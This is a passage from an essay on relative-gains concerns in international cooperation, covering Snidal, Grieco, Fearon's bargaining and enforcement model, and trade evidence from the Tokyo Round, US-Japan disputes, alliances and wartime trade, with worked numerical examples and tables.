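If two states care only about the gap between them, no deal can please both, but when there is a third state, two of them can sign a deal that pleases both because the outsider bears the relative loss. Suppose any two of the three can sign a deal worth 1 to each partner. Each figure below is a state's own gain minus the average gain of the other two.

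| Deals signed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A with B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A with B, A with C | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| All three pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once A and B have signed, C is worse off than if nobody had, so it seeks an agreement with A. B and C then have a reason to sign with each other. All three end up in the same relative position as at the start, but each is richer by 2, and none wants to withdraw because it would fall behind. Here the wish for a better relative position leads states to cooperate more, much as it leads them to build more weapons in an arms race.

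### When nobody is left outside

This reasoning assumes that some states are outside the agreement and do not benefit from it. If all n states join one agreement, A compares its own gain with the average gain of the others and accepts only if that average is less than 1/r times its own. This condition does not depend on n. A state with an r of 1 that gained 2 from a worldwide treaty while every other state gained 5 would object just as strongly if there were 190 states as if there were two.

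Outsiders can also benefit without signing. The World Trade Organization (WTO) principle of nondiscrimination requires a member to extend any trade benefit it gives one member to all of them, as Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger (2026) explain in *Trade Cooperation in an Age of Geopolitics*. Suppose there are five states, A's r is 1, and the tariff deal brings each of the three outsiders 2 billion. The deal is then worth 2 − (5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = −0.75 billion to A, compared with +0.75 billion when the outsiders got nothing. A state worried about its position may therefore prefer a small club to an open agreement, even if the open agreement would make it richer.

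### Grieco's objection and Snidal's proof

Snidal's further proof, in the 1993 exchange by Grieco and colleagues, answered the charge that his assumptions avoided the realist case. Such a proof holds only for the preferences it covers, and Grieco's picture of states suggests some preferences for which adding more states may not help. The simple version divided a fixed amount of concern among more and more states. Suppose instead that A has a separate k, Grieco's coefficient of sensitivity to gaps, of 1 towards every other state. A would then accept a deal that gave B up to twice A's gain if there were two states, three times if there were three, and five times if there were five. The problem still fades, because Grieco's formula counts A's lead over each outsider as a benefit. But a defensive positionalist cares only about not falling behind, so it places no value on a lead over C. With a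 k of 1, such a state would refuse to let B gain more than twice as much as itself, however many outsiders there were. Outsiders would help only if A was already behind some of them and could use the deal to catch up.

The province example leads to a similar conclusion without assuming that A cares about position for its own sake. When war cost 10, a deal worth 2 to A and 4 to B had a net value of −3 to A, because B's lead would help it take the province. Now suppose that C is also going to attack, for another province worth 50, and that A's gain of 2 would reduce C's chance of winning by 0.1. That reduction is worth 5 to A, so the deal's net value rises to +2 and A signs. If C is not going to attack, the net value is still −3.

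Even when C is a threat, the deal can benefit A only if A can use the same strength against both enemies, as it might with a fleet that can sail between two coasts. If A has to commit its new weapons to one front, the deal is worth −3 whichever front it chooses, because weapons used to hold back C leave B with a larger lead. The deal's value to A therefore depends on how many threats A's own gain would help it meet, and the number of states in the world is a poor guide to that.

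Extra states can also create dangers that two states do not face. In Powell's bargaining model, two states that know each other's payoffs always settle. But Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, showed that such findings depend on having exactly two parties. In a three-player version, war can occur in equilibrium even without hidden information or commitment problems.

A third party can unsettle a bargain. Suppose three states share land worth 90, and any two can conquer the third at a joint cost of 15, which would leave them with 75. Attacks are unprofitable only if each pair already holds at least 75, so no state can hold more than 15. But three states with at most 15 each would hold only 45 of the 90, so under any division some pair could profit by attacking. An ally against B may therefore make A worry less about B's gains but more about what the ally and B might agree.

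### Percentage gains and the breakup of states

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, objected to two assumptions he found implicit in analyses like Snidal's. These analyses measure gains in absolute amounts, whereas Mosher held that states compare percentage gains. They also leave out the origin of new states, which now usually form when an existing state breaks up. After changing both assumptions, Mosher found that relative-gains concerns can continue to inhibit cooperation "under many conditions" as the number of states increases.

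This could happen because the same deal gives a smaller partner a larger percentage gain, which can cancel the effect of having more states. Suppose that A and B each have an income of 100, A's r is 1, and B breaks up into two states with incomes of 50. A can sign a deal with one of them that adds 2 to each side's income. In absolute terms, the deal is worth 2 − 2/2 = 1 to A, whereas the same deal with the undivided B was worth nothing. In percentages, A gains 2 percent and its partner 4 percent, so the deal is worth 2 − 4/2 = 0, as it was before the breakup. If B had broken into ten equal states, the partner would gain 20 percent, and A would again get 2 − 20/10 = 0.

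The cancellation is exact only because the successor states are equal and A gives each the same weight. When states are very unequal, equal weights on percentage gains give odd results. Germany would worry as much about a 5 percent rise in Luxembourg's income as about a 5 percent rise in France's, though Luxembourg's would buy far fewer weapons. If A gives larger states more weight, which seems more realistic, a small partner's high percentage gain matters less.

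Whether breakup reduces A's concern also depends on how the successors behave. If they still act together against A, a gain for one strengthens them all, so A has as much reason for concern as before. If they quarrel, a gain for one may even help A by keeping another occupied. The Soviet Union, one of Mosher's two examples, broke up into fifteen states, and two of them, Russia and Ukraine, have since fought a major war. A Western government that once feared Soviet gains had little reason to fear Ukraine's. Behavior also matters when states merge, as in the European Union, Mosher's other example. An outsider might become warier of the members' gains if they pooled their armed forces, but has less reason to if they pool only their trade policy.

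### When one rival carries most of the weight

The least realistic part of the simple version is that each state spreads r evenly across the others. In a bipolar system, which has two great powers, each watches the other far more closely than it watches anyone else. In a multipolar system, which has several, states spread the weight more widely. In the next table, there are five states and r is 1. A puts part of its weight on its main rival and divides the rest equally among the other three.

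| Share of A's weight on its rival | Most the rival can gain for each 1 A gains | Most any other partner can gain for each 1 A gains |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (even spread) | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 12 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 30 |
| 100% | 1 | no limit |

When A places 90 percent of its weight on its rival, it is almost as wary of a deal with that rival as if no other states existed, but it would accept very lopsided deals with the rest. Adding another fifty small states would not change the middle column if A kept the same share of its weight on its rival.

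Snidal allowed for something like this, concluding that relative gains could still influence who cooperates with whom if a few states matter far more than the rest. His result convincingly answers the claim that anarchy makes relative gains a serious obstacle everywhere. Among ten states with one bitter rivalry, 44 of the 45 possible pairs are free of it. But the remaining pair may be the one whose cooperation matters most, as with the United States and China, the world's two largest trading economies and the leading rivals in AI.

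The same rivalry can make each great power more eager to cooperate with third countries. Suppose that A puts a weight of 0.8 on B's gains and none on C's, and C offers a deal worth 2 to whichever of A and B signs it. A gets 2 by signing, but if it declines and B signs instead, A's utility is −0.8 × 2 = −1.6. To keep B out, A would even sign a deal that left it up to 1.6 worse off. C can use this to demand better terms from both, and A may accept terms that it would reject if B could not sign instead.

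The Cold War may be an example. Quah (2025) recalls in *Multilateralism Can Survive the Loss of Consensus* that Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy advanced American leadership in open markets and free trade to counter communism. This fits the calculation, but the United States also had ordinary commercial reasons to want open markets, and it shared security interests with many of the countries involved.

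*Geopolitics and the World Trading System* (Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger, 2024) models how such a rivalry would affect tariffs. In the model, two rivals trade in a world with one neutral country. Each rival's government maximises its own welfare plus a weight, ρ, times its lead over the other, which is Grieco's formula with ρ in place of k. The neutral government cares only about its own welfare.

If the three countries set tariffs without an agreement, the rivalry raises at least one rival's tariff. The effect on the other tariffs depends on how governments respond to each other. If each answers a higher tariff with a higher one of its own, the rivals' tariffs on each other both rise, while tariffs between one rival and the neutral country may fall. A rival has reason to cut its tariff on neutral goods to draw trade away from its adversary. If governments instead answer higher tariffs with lower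 ones, the rivalry may raise one tariff and reduce all the others.

Mattoo and colleagues also found that the two rivals can gain from a trade agreement unless dominating each other is their only aim, whether or not the model includes the neutral country. This agrees with the earlier result that some acceptable split exists for any r below 1, provided that the states can divide the gain freely. But they cannot do that under the nondiscrimination rule, because a tariff cut meant to shift income from one rival to the other also changes what the neutral country receives.

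The rivals' settlement may then hurt the third country. In the Phase One agreement of 2020, China promised to buy specific quantities of American goods. Mattoo and colleagues report that World Bank research at the time predicted gains for both countries compared with further escalation, but losses for exporters in Europe, Latin America and elsewhere if China switched its purchases to the United States. They propose an exemption from WTO rules that would let rivals adjust tariffs on each other, provided that their prices in trade with third countries stay the same. They admit that this condition would be technically complex to apply. It would also make a deal less attractive to a government that wanted to gain on outsiders as well as on its rival.

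## Is the obstacle the rival's gain or the terms of the deal?

State A may turn down the tariff deal, worth 2 billion dollars a year to A and 5 billion to B, because it thinks it can get 3.5 billion if it waits. An observer might easily mistake this for fear of what B would do with its 5 billion, since in both cases A complains that B is getting too much. James Fearon treats the two as separate obstacles in *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*. Fear of B's gain is a relative-gains problem, while holding out for more is a bargaining problem, in which both states prefer any of several agreements to none but disagree about which is best, as in the battle of the sexes game.

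### The Pareto frontier

An agreement is on the Pareto frontier if neither side could do better without the other doing worse. Suppose A and B could gain a total of 7 billion a year from freer trade. A limited agreement that gives them 2 billion each is below the frontier, because they could both do better with 3.5 billion each. From there, A can get 5 billion only if B drops to 2 billion.

Two states that defect in a prisoner's dilemma end up below the Pareto frontier, so both could gain by cooperating. Institutionalists mostly studied how to get such states to the frontier. Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that the problem in global communications was instead that states disagreed about which point on the frontier to choose.

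States disagreed about basic principles for radio and television broadcasting and for remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), and some were far more powerful than others. They created no international regime, and the stronger states did as they pleased. A government can broadcast across a border without its neighbour's help.

States did create regimes for allocating radio frequencies and for telecommunications, where power was more evenly spread and they needed each other's cooperation. Two stations on the same frequency can drown each other out. According to Krasner, there was little conflict over frequencies before the 1970s or over telecommunications before the 1980s, because the main aim was to avoid outcomes that nobody wanted. New technologies then changed states' interests and power, and states began to fight over the terms. Relative bargaining power largely decided the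 results. Krasner accepted that every state would have been worse off without the regimes, but thought that scholars who concentrated on information and monitoring had overlooked the role of power.

This is good evidence that states fight over shares, but it does not show that they feared what other states would do with their shares. Fearon notes that Krasner and the advocates of the relative-gains argument cited each other for support, and he considers the connection between their arguments dubious.

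The word "relative" adds to the confusion. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Miller argues that all gains are relative from a bargaining perspective, because a better deal for one side is a worse deal for the other. By this standard, India suffered a relative loss in 1993 when it reaffirmed the existing border with China, since it got less than it wanted. Miller's argument describes movement along the frontier well, but two states that move up to the frontier can both gain. A state can also suffer a relative loss in Miller's sense to a partner that poses no danger to it.

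### Bargaining first, enforcement second

Krasner thought bargaining over shares was the main problem in communications, while the institutionalists emphasised cheating. Fearon objected that states usually face both problems, because they have to agree on terms before they can enforce them.

Fearon's model has two phases. In the first, two states choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Each waits for the other to give in, and both lose out until they agree. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. In the second phase, the states play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on the agreed terms. If either is caught cheating, both defect forever.

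Let d be the discount rate, so that a d of 0.1 means that states value next year's payoffs about 10 percent less than this year's. Let L be the number of years before a state notices that its partner has cheated. If cheating brings a state a per year until then, cooperation brings it z per year and mutual defection costs it c per year, it will keep the agreement when

d × L ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)].

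Both states must meet this condition. A lower d or faster detection makes that easier, as the institutionalists argued. A lopsided deal is harder to enforce because the state with the smaller share has less to lose by cheating. That state may still comply if it would suffer badly without cooperation.

A low discount rate has the opposite effect on bargaining. Suppose the states are fighting over a prize worth 1 a year, and each loses 5 a year while they have no agreement. With a d of 0.1, winning the prize for ever is worth 1 / 0.1 = 10. A state loses 5 by holding out for another year, so it will do so only if the other state is likely enough to give in. The expected gain from holding out equals the loss when each state gives in at a rate of 0.5 a year. Either one can end the dispute, so the average wait is one year. Fearon calculated that such states would agree within a year about 63 percent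 of the time.

If d falls to 0.05, the prize is worth 20 but a year's delay still means a loss of 5, so each state is willing to hold out longer and the average wait doubles. The next table extends Fearon's example with new calculations, which assume that cheating brings in 20 a year until the other side notices.

| Discount rate | Longest that cheating could go unnoticed without ruining the deal | Average wait for an agreement |
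|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 years | 6 months |
| 0.1 | 2.2 years | 1 year |
| 0.05 | 4.5 years | 2 years |
| 0.02 | 11 years | 5 years |

Patient states can therefore enforce agreements that are harder to monitor, but may take longer to reach them. In this example, the delay uses up one eleventh of the total value of cooperation at every discount rate, by the states' own valuation, because more patient states also mind waiting less. But citizens who pay for five years of an arms race may be less patient than their government.

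The model shows only that a long shadow of the future can prolong bargaining. It has other equilibria in which one state may give in at once. It also allows only two deals, while real negotiators can often settle on something in between. When Fearon considered models with a full range of compromises, he found that states that know each other's payoffs typically agree immediately, however patient they are. If they are unsure of those payoffs, long delays are again possible, because a state may hold out to show that it can do without a deal.

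Fearon also warned that studies of negotiations tend to understate the importance of cheating. Governments seldom negotiate seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable, so historians mostly see cases where enforcement was manageable. This may partly explain Krasner's results. A country can usually tell when another is transmitting on its frequency and can transmit on that country's frequency in return, so the main dispute is over terms.

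### The early American–Soviet arms race

The United States and the Soviet Union expected to deal with each other for decades, and both found the arms race expensive. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, those conditions should have encouraged them to improve verification and limit their weapons, but they made little progress in the 1950s.

Monitoring was part of the problem. The Soviet government refused to allow inspectors on its territory because it expected them to spy, and American officials said arms control would be unenforceable without inspectors. But monitoring doesn't seem to have been the main American concern. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, supported President Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal for aerial inspection. According to Fearon, Dulles saw the proposal as a way to relieve public pressure for arms control while the United States continued a race in which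 it was doing well.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred an unrestricted arms race to any agreement they could expect to reach with Moscow, which would make the case a deadlock. Fearon thought it was better described as a war of attrition, in which Washington did want a settlement but expected better terms if it waited. Dulles wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet bloc's economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", and that America's greater military potential gave it bargaining power that it should not give up for little in return.

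From the early 1960s, satellites made it possible to count missiles, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not sign SALT I, their first agreement to limit long-range missiles, until 1972. In the talks, they argued mainly about which missiles to count, what levels to allow and where each side could put its missile defences. This supports Fearon's claim that the terms were a bigger obstacle than enforcement.

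It is less clear that the case separates bargaining from fear of a rival's gain. When two states negotiate over missiles, the side that gets the larger share can use it to threaten the other. A government that wants an advantage and a government that fears its rival's advantage may therefore demand the same terms. Dulles hoped American strength would bring a better settlement later, which a Soviet leader worried about relative gains would have feared.

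### When the rival's gain is the obstacle

Fearon gives two conditions for a relative-gains problem to prevent a deal that would benefit both sides:

- The states cannot commit themselves not to use an advantage from the deal to extract more later.
- They cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their current relative bargaining power.

The first condition is a commitment problem, but tit for tat may not solve it. Suppose that B would gain 4 by seizing a border district but lose 6 if A responded with sanctions. B leaves the district alone. Now suppose that a trade deal makes B less dependent on A, so that B would lose only 3 from the same sanctions. B would now gain by seizing the district even if A retaliated, so the threat of sanctions no longer deters it. A also had no earlier breach to retaliate against, because B has kept every promise in the trade deal.

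Fearon gives civil wars as another example. If two factions agree to share power and one gains control of the state, it may be able to disarm the other in a single betrayal. The disarmed faction would then have no later round in which to respond.

Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars, in surprise attacks where striking first brings an advantage, and in bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power. One of his examples is Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938, when it gave up the border districts that contained its main fortifications. Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands the following March.

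A longer future can make this problem worse too. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* models players who repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changes. The model predicts more waste when further rounds are more likely, because the players have more to lose from a shift in strength. A long stalemate between patient governments could therefore result from either obstacle.

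The second condition is harder to meet than it may seem. In the province example, A refused a deal that gave it 2 and B 4, but would have accepted 3 each. States that can divide the gains freely should be able to find such a split. Fearon complains that advocates of the relative-gains argument have not explained when states would be unable to do so.

The deal may fail because the states cannot agree on how to split the gains. Suppose each unit of gain helps B's army twice as much as it helps A's. A then needs 4 of the 6 units to keep the odds in a war unchanged. B may think A is greedy and hold out for half. If the talks fail, A's motive is fear, but a bargaining problem has prevented the split that would have eased it. Fearon suggests that relative-gains problems may arise only when there is also a bargaining problem. He allows one exception, that states might be so averse to risk, and so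 unsure how a deal will affect their relative power, that they prefer no deal to any split.

Snidal had raised the same objection in 1991. Grieco answered in 1993 that states "can and sometimes do receive unequal gains", and that it was implausible that they would routinely bargain their concerns away. This is true, but an unequal deal that both sides sign is still cooperation. To support his argument, Grieco needs cases in which states gave up a deal because they could not make the gains equal enough. These are most likely where the gains are hard to divide. If B's engineers learn a valuable technique from a joint project, for example, B can't hand back half of what they know. B could offer A money instead, but A might want more than B is willing to pay, or doubt that B will keep paying.

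### Telling the two apart

To show that fear of relative gains caused a stalemate, Fearon would require evidence that leaders on at least one side expected a specific disadvantage to lead to military danger or economic extortion by the other state. Worry about losing a growing industry isn't enough, because leaders might have wanted the industry for its income, and would then have bargained just as hard with a harmless partner.

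Internal records are better evidence than public statements, because a government that wants a larger share has a reason to say it is afraid. Fearon notes that when American military officials objected that SALT I would be hard to monitor, they were often looking for an acceptable way to say they disliked its terms.

A government's reaction to a changed offer can reveal more. The table compares a state that cares only about its own gain with one that gives B's gain a weight r of one half. Values are in billions of dollars a year.

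| Offer (A's gain, B's gain) | Value to A if it only wants more for itself | Value to A if it also minds B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original deal (2, 5) | 2 | −0.5 |
| B pays A 1 billion (3, 4) | 3 | 1 |
| B's gain falls and A's stays the same (2, 3) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both gains double (4, 10) | 4 | −1 |

Both types of state would like the payment from B, so A's acceptance of it would reveal little about which type A is. Reducing B's gain without giving A anything makes the deal acceptable only to the state that minds B's gain. Doubling both gains makes that state more reluctant. In real talks, an analyst could check whether A asks for more money or for limits on what B receives, such as keeping B's arms makers out of a joint project. But A might demand such limits as a bargaining chip and drop them once B offered more money.

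A deadline can also help distinguish the two obstacles. A state holding out for better terms has less reason to wait once it believes that no better offer will come, while a state that fears its partner's gain will still fear it when time runs out. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, shortly before the American president's authority to negotiate expired. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let similar deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon points out that the 1990 deadline was perhaps less credible because the law allowed an extension. The two sides eventually agreed, so at least one set of terms was acceptable to both.

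## Have governments given up gains to keep a partner from gaining more?

Fearon wanted evidence of what leaders expected, but trade figures and treaty texts contain little of it. A refusal alone is weak evidence of a government's motive. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a government fears its partner's gain and an 80 percent chance that it is protecting a domestic industry. A fearful government would reject a particular deal 80 percent of the time, and a protectionist government would reject it 60 percent of the time. After seeing the refusal, the analyst should raise the estimated chance that the government is fearful only from 20 to 25 percent.

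The same government might also ask for a limit on what its partner may learn from the deal, although the limit would bring it no money. If a fearful government would do this half of the time and a protectionist one only 5 percent of the time, the request would raise the estimated probability that this government is fearful to 77 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why the details of a negotiation can be better evidence of motive than its result.

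### The Tokyo Round codes

The Tokyo Round was a series of trade talks held from 1973 to 1979 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the WTO. Negotiators wrote codes to limit non-tariff barriers, which are obstacles to imports other than customs duties. In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco used these codes to test his theory from *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* against the institutionalist one. For the years 1980 to 1987, he examined how well governments kept the rules, how they settled disputes and whether they managed to write further rules. He focused on the United States and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union.

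The codes on customs valuation, import licensing and anti-dumping duties worked fairly well, but those on subsidies, government procurement and technical standards did much worse. In 1983, for example, a panel found against the Community's export subsidies on pasta, but the Community blocked the ruling. The procurement code required governments to let foreign firms compete for some public contracts. Its members extended it slightly in the 1980s but left out most purchases of telecommunications and heavy electrical equipment, where the contracts were large.

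Grieco compared the codes to argue that fear of cheating did not explain why some worked less well than others. The same governments had signed them, expected to keep trading for decades, and had similar committees and dispute procedures for each. If repeated dealings and good institutions were enough, the codes should have worked about equally well. Grieco thought that European fears of larger American gains better explained the trouble over procurement and standards.

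The comparison is clever, but it doesn't hold the risk of cheating constant, because some of the codes that did badly were also among the easiest to evade. An importer who pays too much duty can see the bill and complain, but a procurement official can quietly write a specification that only one local firm meets, and the losing bidder may never be able to prove it.

Domestic lobbies are a more serious rival explanation. Europe's state telephone companies bought most of their equipment from national suppliers, who would have lost orders to foreign firms under an open system, whether those firms were American, Japanese or Swedish. Farm lobbies defended subsidies with equal determination. A government that gave in to these groups would have behaved much like one that feared American gains.

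Bargaining may also explain part of the pattern. In 1993 Washington and Brussels agreed to open purchases of heavy electrical equipment, so the earlier refusal was not final. They could not agree on telecommunications, and the United States imposed sanctions.

Grieco's finding is important if it is correct, because he chose partners with almost no reason to fear each other militarily. But the lack of military fear also makes his interpretation harder to establish. Meeting Fearon's standard would require records showing that European officials expected the United States to use its larger gain against them, and were not just worried about losing income and jobs.

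### American policy towards Japan

By the late 1980s, Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in several industries, and many in Washington thought the Japanese government had helped. In *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno asked whether the United States had tried to hold back Japan's gains in aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Japan was an ally that relied on American troops for its defence. But Grieco had predicted that a declining power would mind its partners' gains more, and many Americans believed their country was declining.

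The aircraft case concerned the FS-X, a fighter for the Japanese air force. *Troubled Partnership* (Lorell 1995), a history written for the US Air Force, recounts that the Pentagon had opposed a fighter that Japan would design and build by itself. In 1988 the two governments agreed to develop a modified version of the American F-16 together. Members of Congress and Commerce Department officials then objected that the project would teach Japanese firms skills they could later use to build airliners. The new Bush administration reopened the agreement in 1989. It got Japan to promise American firms about 40 percent of the production work and restricted Japan's access to some of the aircraft's software.

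The share of the work is poor evidence of concern for relative gains, since any government would like more orders for its own firms. The software restrictions are better evidence, because they limited what Japan learned and brought in no immediate revenue. Even so, most of the critics worried about Boeing's future sales rather than a Japanese attack, so the desire to stay rich would have been enough to justify the restrictions. The United States also went ahead with the deal after changing its terms.

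In the satellite case, Japanese public agencies had been buying satellites from Japanese manufacturers to build up a domestic industry. In 1989 the United States listed this as an unfair practice under "Super 301", a provision of the 1988 trade act that allowed it to threaten sanctions. The two sides reached an understanding in June 1990, and the United States imposed no sanctions. Sato, Kosuge and van Fenema (1999) report that Japan largely kept to the terms, although they were not legally binding.

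Japan agreed to let foreign firms compete for its satellites, except those it bought for research and development. The agreement increased American sales and took protected orders in Japan away from a young competitor. A government that cared only about its own income would have asked for the same terms, so Mastanduno's reading is plausible but hard to confirm.

High-definition television turned out differently. Supporters of an American programme argued that Japan's lead in the new sets would carry over into displays and computer chips, some of which had military uses. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $30 million for work on displays. But senior economic officials in the White House didn't think the government should pick industries to support, and Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher gave up his plans for a larger programme.

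Mastanduno concluded that concern about Japan's gains was widespread in the American government, but that domestic institutions and beliefs affected whether that concern became policy. Washington had a trade office whose job was to press foreign governments to change their practices. It had no comparable office for building up an industry at home, and the officials who would have had to approve the money opposed it. Officials worried about Japan's lead in television even though no policy followed, so the absence of a policy is also weak evidence of whether a government cares about relative gains.

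Liberman objected that earlier studies claiming to find concern for relative gains had not separated policies meant to increase security from those meant to increase prosperity, and had exaggerated their conclusions. The criticism applies to much of the evidence on Japan. In the satellite dispute, for example, we can explain both sides' behaviour without assuming that either feared force or coercion.

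### Do allies trade more?

A few negotiations may be unrepresentative, so other researchers have looked for a pattern across many pairs of countries. Joanne Gowa's theory of security externalities predicts that governments will trade more freely with allies than with adversaries.

Gowa and Mansfield (1993), in *Power Politics and International Trade*, tested the prediction on trade between pairs of major powers over the 80 years from 1905. They expected alliances to affect trade more in a bipolar world, where a great power can't easily change sides. In a multipolar world, an ally may later become an enemy, so a state has less reason to make it richer.

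Studies like this start from what economists call a gravity model, in which two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. In simplified form,

ln(trade) = a + b ln(income of A) + c ln(income of B) − d ln(distance) + e × alliance,

where "alliance" is 1 for allies and 0 for other pairs. If e were 0.5, for example, allies would trade about 65 percent more than two otherwise similar countries without an alliance. Researchers can then estimate e separately for bipolar and multipolar periods. Gowa and Mansfield found a large and statistically significant effect, and it was stronger under bipolarity.

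The estimate for bipolarity depends on a single period, the Cold War. In those years, most allied pairs of major powers were rich democracies with market economies, such as Britain and the United States. Many of the pairs without an alliance included the Soviet Union, whose planned economy would have traded little with the West even if relations had been friendlier. A statistical model can therefore easily overstate how much alliances increased trade.

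Morrow, Siverson and Tabares (1998), in *The Political Determinants of International Trade*, tried to separate these causes. They also applied a gravity model to trade among the major powers, covering 1907 to 1990, and included measures of alliances, democracy and shared political interests. Pairs of democracies traded more with each other, as did countries with similar interests. Alliances did not consistently increase trade once they accounted for whether the world was bipolar or multipolar.

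This weakens the earlier result a good deal, although shared interests fit the theory of security externalities quite well. Countries whose interests agree have less to fear from each other's wealth, with or without a treaty. But they may also trade more because companies expect fewer disputes. A firm deciding whether to build a factory that depends on exports will avoid a market that a war or embargo could close, even if its own government does nothing to discourage the trade.

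In a later paper, *Alliances, Imperfect Markets, and Major-Power Trade* (2004), Gowa and Mansfield found that alliances had a stronger effect on trade in goods with large economies of scale. They reason that the makers of such goods often have to invest heavily before they can export, and that an alliance makes the importing government less likely to take advantage of them once the money is spent. This explanation, in which an alliance increases trade by making a promise more believable, is closer to the institutionalists' concern with cheating than to relative gains.

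None of these studies measures how much more one state gained than its partner, and Gowa's theory concerns everything an adversary gains from trade, even if the other state gains more. The trade data can therefore support the broader view that security affects trade without supporting Grieco's claim that states compare their gains.

### Trade with likely enemies

Britain kept its market open to Germany until the First World War, although the two were building battleships against each other and German industry was growing faster than Britain's. The United States sold Japan oil and scrap metal through most of the 1930s. Liberman chose these two relationships because security fears were especially likely to restrict trade in them, and concluded that relative economic gains are not very important in a multipolar world.

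Liberman's explanation is that a state with several possible enemies and allies is unlikely to make itself safer by cutting off trade with one of them. Britain nearly went to war with France over Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898, and it settled its main colonial disputes with France only in 1904 and with Russia only in 1907. Weakening Germany around 1900 might have helped France or Russia, and Britain could have ended up fighting either of them. Other countries could also have taken over much of the trade that Britain gave up.

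This explanation works less well for the last years before each war. By 1912 it was fairly clear which side Britain would be on, yet it still traded with Germany. The United States changed its policy toward Japan while the world was still multipolar. It restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal in 1940 and froze Japanese assets in July 1941, which in practice stopped the sale of oil. Multipolarity may help explain why trade continued for so long, but it can't explain why trade with Japan stopped.

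*Compound Containment* (Kim 2022) studies cases where a leading power was already strengthening its military position against a challenger and had to decide whether to restrict trade as well.

| Leading power | Challenger | Period | Did it restrict trade to weaken the challenger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Germany | 1898–1914 | largely not |
| United States | Japan | 1939–1941 | yes |
| United States | Soviet Union | 1947–1950 | yes |
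| United States | Soviet Union | last year of the Carter administration | yes |
| United States | Soviet Union | Reagan administration, to 1985 | largely not |
| United States | China | 2009–2016 | no |

Kim argues that the decision depends on which side can more easily find other trading partners. Suppose ending trade would lower A's income by 3 and B's by only 1, because B could buy elsewhere. A would lose ground to B by ending trade, so it should keep trading even if it cares only about the gap. If A would lose 1 and B would lose 3, A would stop trading if its weight r were above 1/3, but would continue if it cared only about its own income.

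If Kim is right, continued trade with an enemy does not show that a government is indifferent to relative gains. Liberman and Kim draw nearly opposite conclusions about motive from the same British decision. To choose between them, we would need to know whether British ministers thought cutting trade would make Britain safer and, if not, why not. Kim uses cabinet papers and other archives to find out, which makes the argument more convincing than one based on trade figures.

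Kim also considers two rival explanations: that domestic groups with a stake in the trade protected it, and that leaders believed trade would make the challenger peaceful. Both are hard to rule out. In the 1906 election, British voters rejected a party divided over tariffs, partly because they feared higher food prices. When President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980, Argentina replaced much of the lost supply and American farmers complained about losing the market. President Reagan lifted the restrictions in April 1981, a decision that either Kim's theory or the farmers' influence could explain.

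The purpose of the American measures against Japan is also ambiguous. Kim distinguishes restrictions meant to weaken a challenger over the longer term from sanctions meant to change its behaviour in a particular dispute. The asset freeze of 1941 came just after Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, while the two governments were still negotiating. The measures could have served both purposes, and different officials may have supported them for different reasons.

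### Trade between countries at war

If relative gains ever stop trade, they should do so in wartime, when most of the doubt about whether a partner is dangerous is gone. *Sleeping with the Enemy*, a statistical study of seven pairs of states since 1870, found that in most cases war had no significant effect on their trade, though it sometimes caused a temporary fall. A study that small can easily miss a real effect. Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor's *Collateral Damage* (2010), which also goes back to 1870 but covers many more countries, found that wars caused large and lasting losses of trade. This is better evidence about the average war, but it doesn't explain why some trade survives.

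According to *Trade in War*, a book on economic cooperation between enemies, governments at war decide product by product whether to trade with the enemy. They consider how quickly the enemy could gain a military advantage from a product and how much revenue they would lose by banning it. They ban products that the enemy can use quickly and that bring in little revenue. They allow trade in a product if the enemy would need longer to gain a military advantage from it than the war is likely to last. They may also allow sales of a product with a quick military use if losing the revenue would do lasting damage to their own security.

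Such a government cares about its enemy's gains, but it also cares about its own strength after the war. Total trade figures can hide this kind of policy, in peacetime as well as in war. If militarily useful goods make up 5 percent of the trade between two countries, banning them all reduces the total by only 5 percent, and trade often changes by more than that from one year to the next. Lists of prohibited goods are more informative, especially when a government has banned a product its own firms were eager to sell.

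## How much do people care whether another country gains more?

In an experiment, researchers can change only the partner's gain and compare what people choose. Historians can't do this with a real case, such as by rerunning the FS-X talks with a smaller gain for Japan to see whether Washington would have worried less. The participants in these experiments, though, are usually students or members of the public rather than the officials who run foreign policy.

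### Competitive play in the laboratory

David Messick and Warren Thorngate, in *Relative Gain Maximization in Experimental Games* (1967), studied pairs of people playing simple games for points. A player who sees only their own score can only try to raise it. When players could see both scores, they competed more, trying to outscore the other player or at least to avoid being outscored. How much people mind a gap therefore depends partly on whether they see it. Monthly news reports of a trade deficit with China may have a similar effect on voters.

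Earlier experiments had found competitive play even where it could only lower a player's own score. Shutters (2026), in *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game*, revisits the games that Alvin Scodel, J. Sayer Minas and their colleagues ran between 1959 and 1962. One of them had these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

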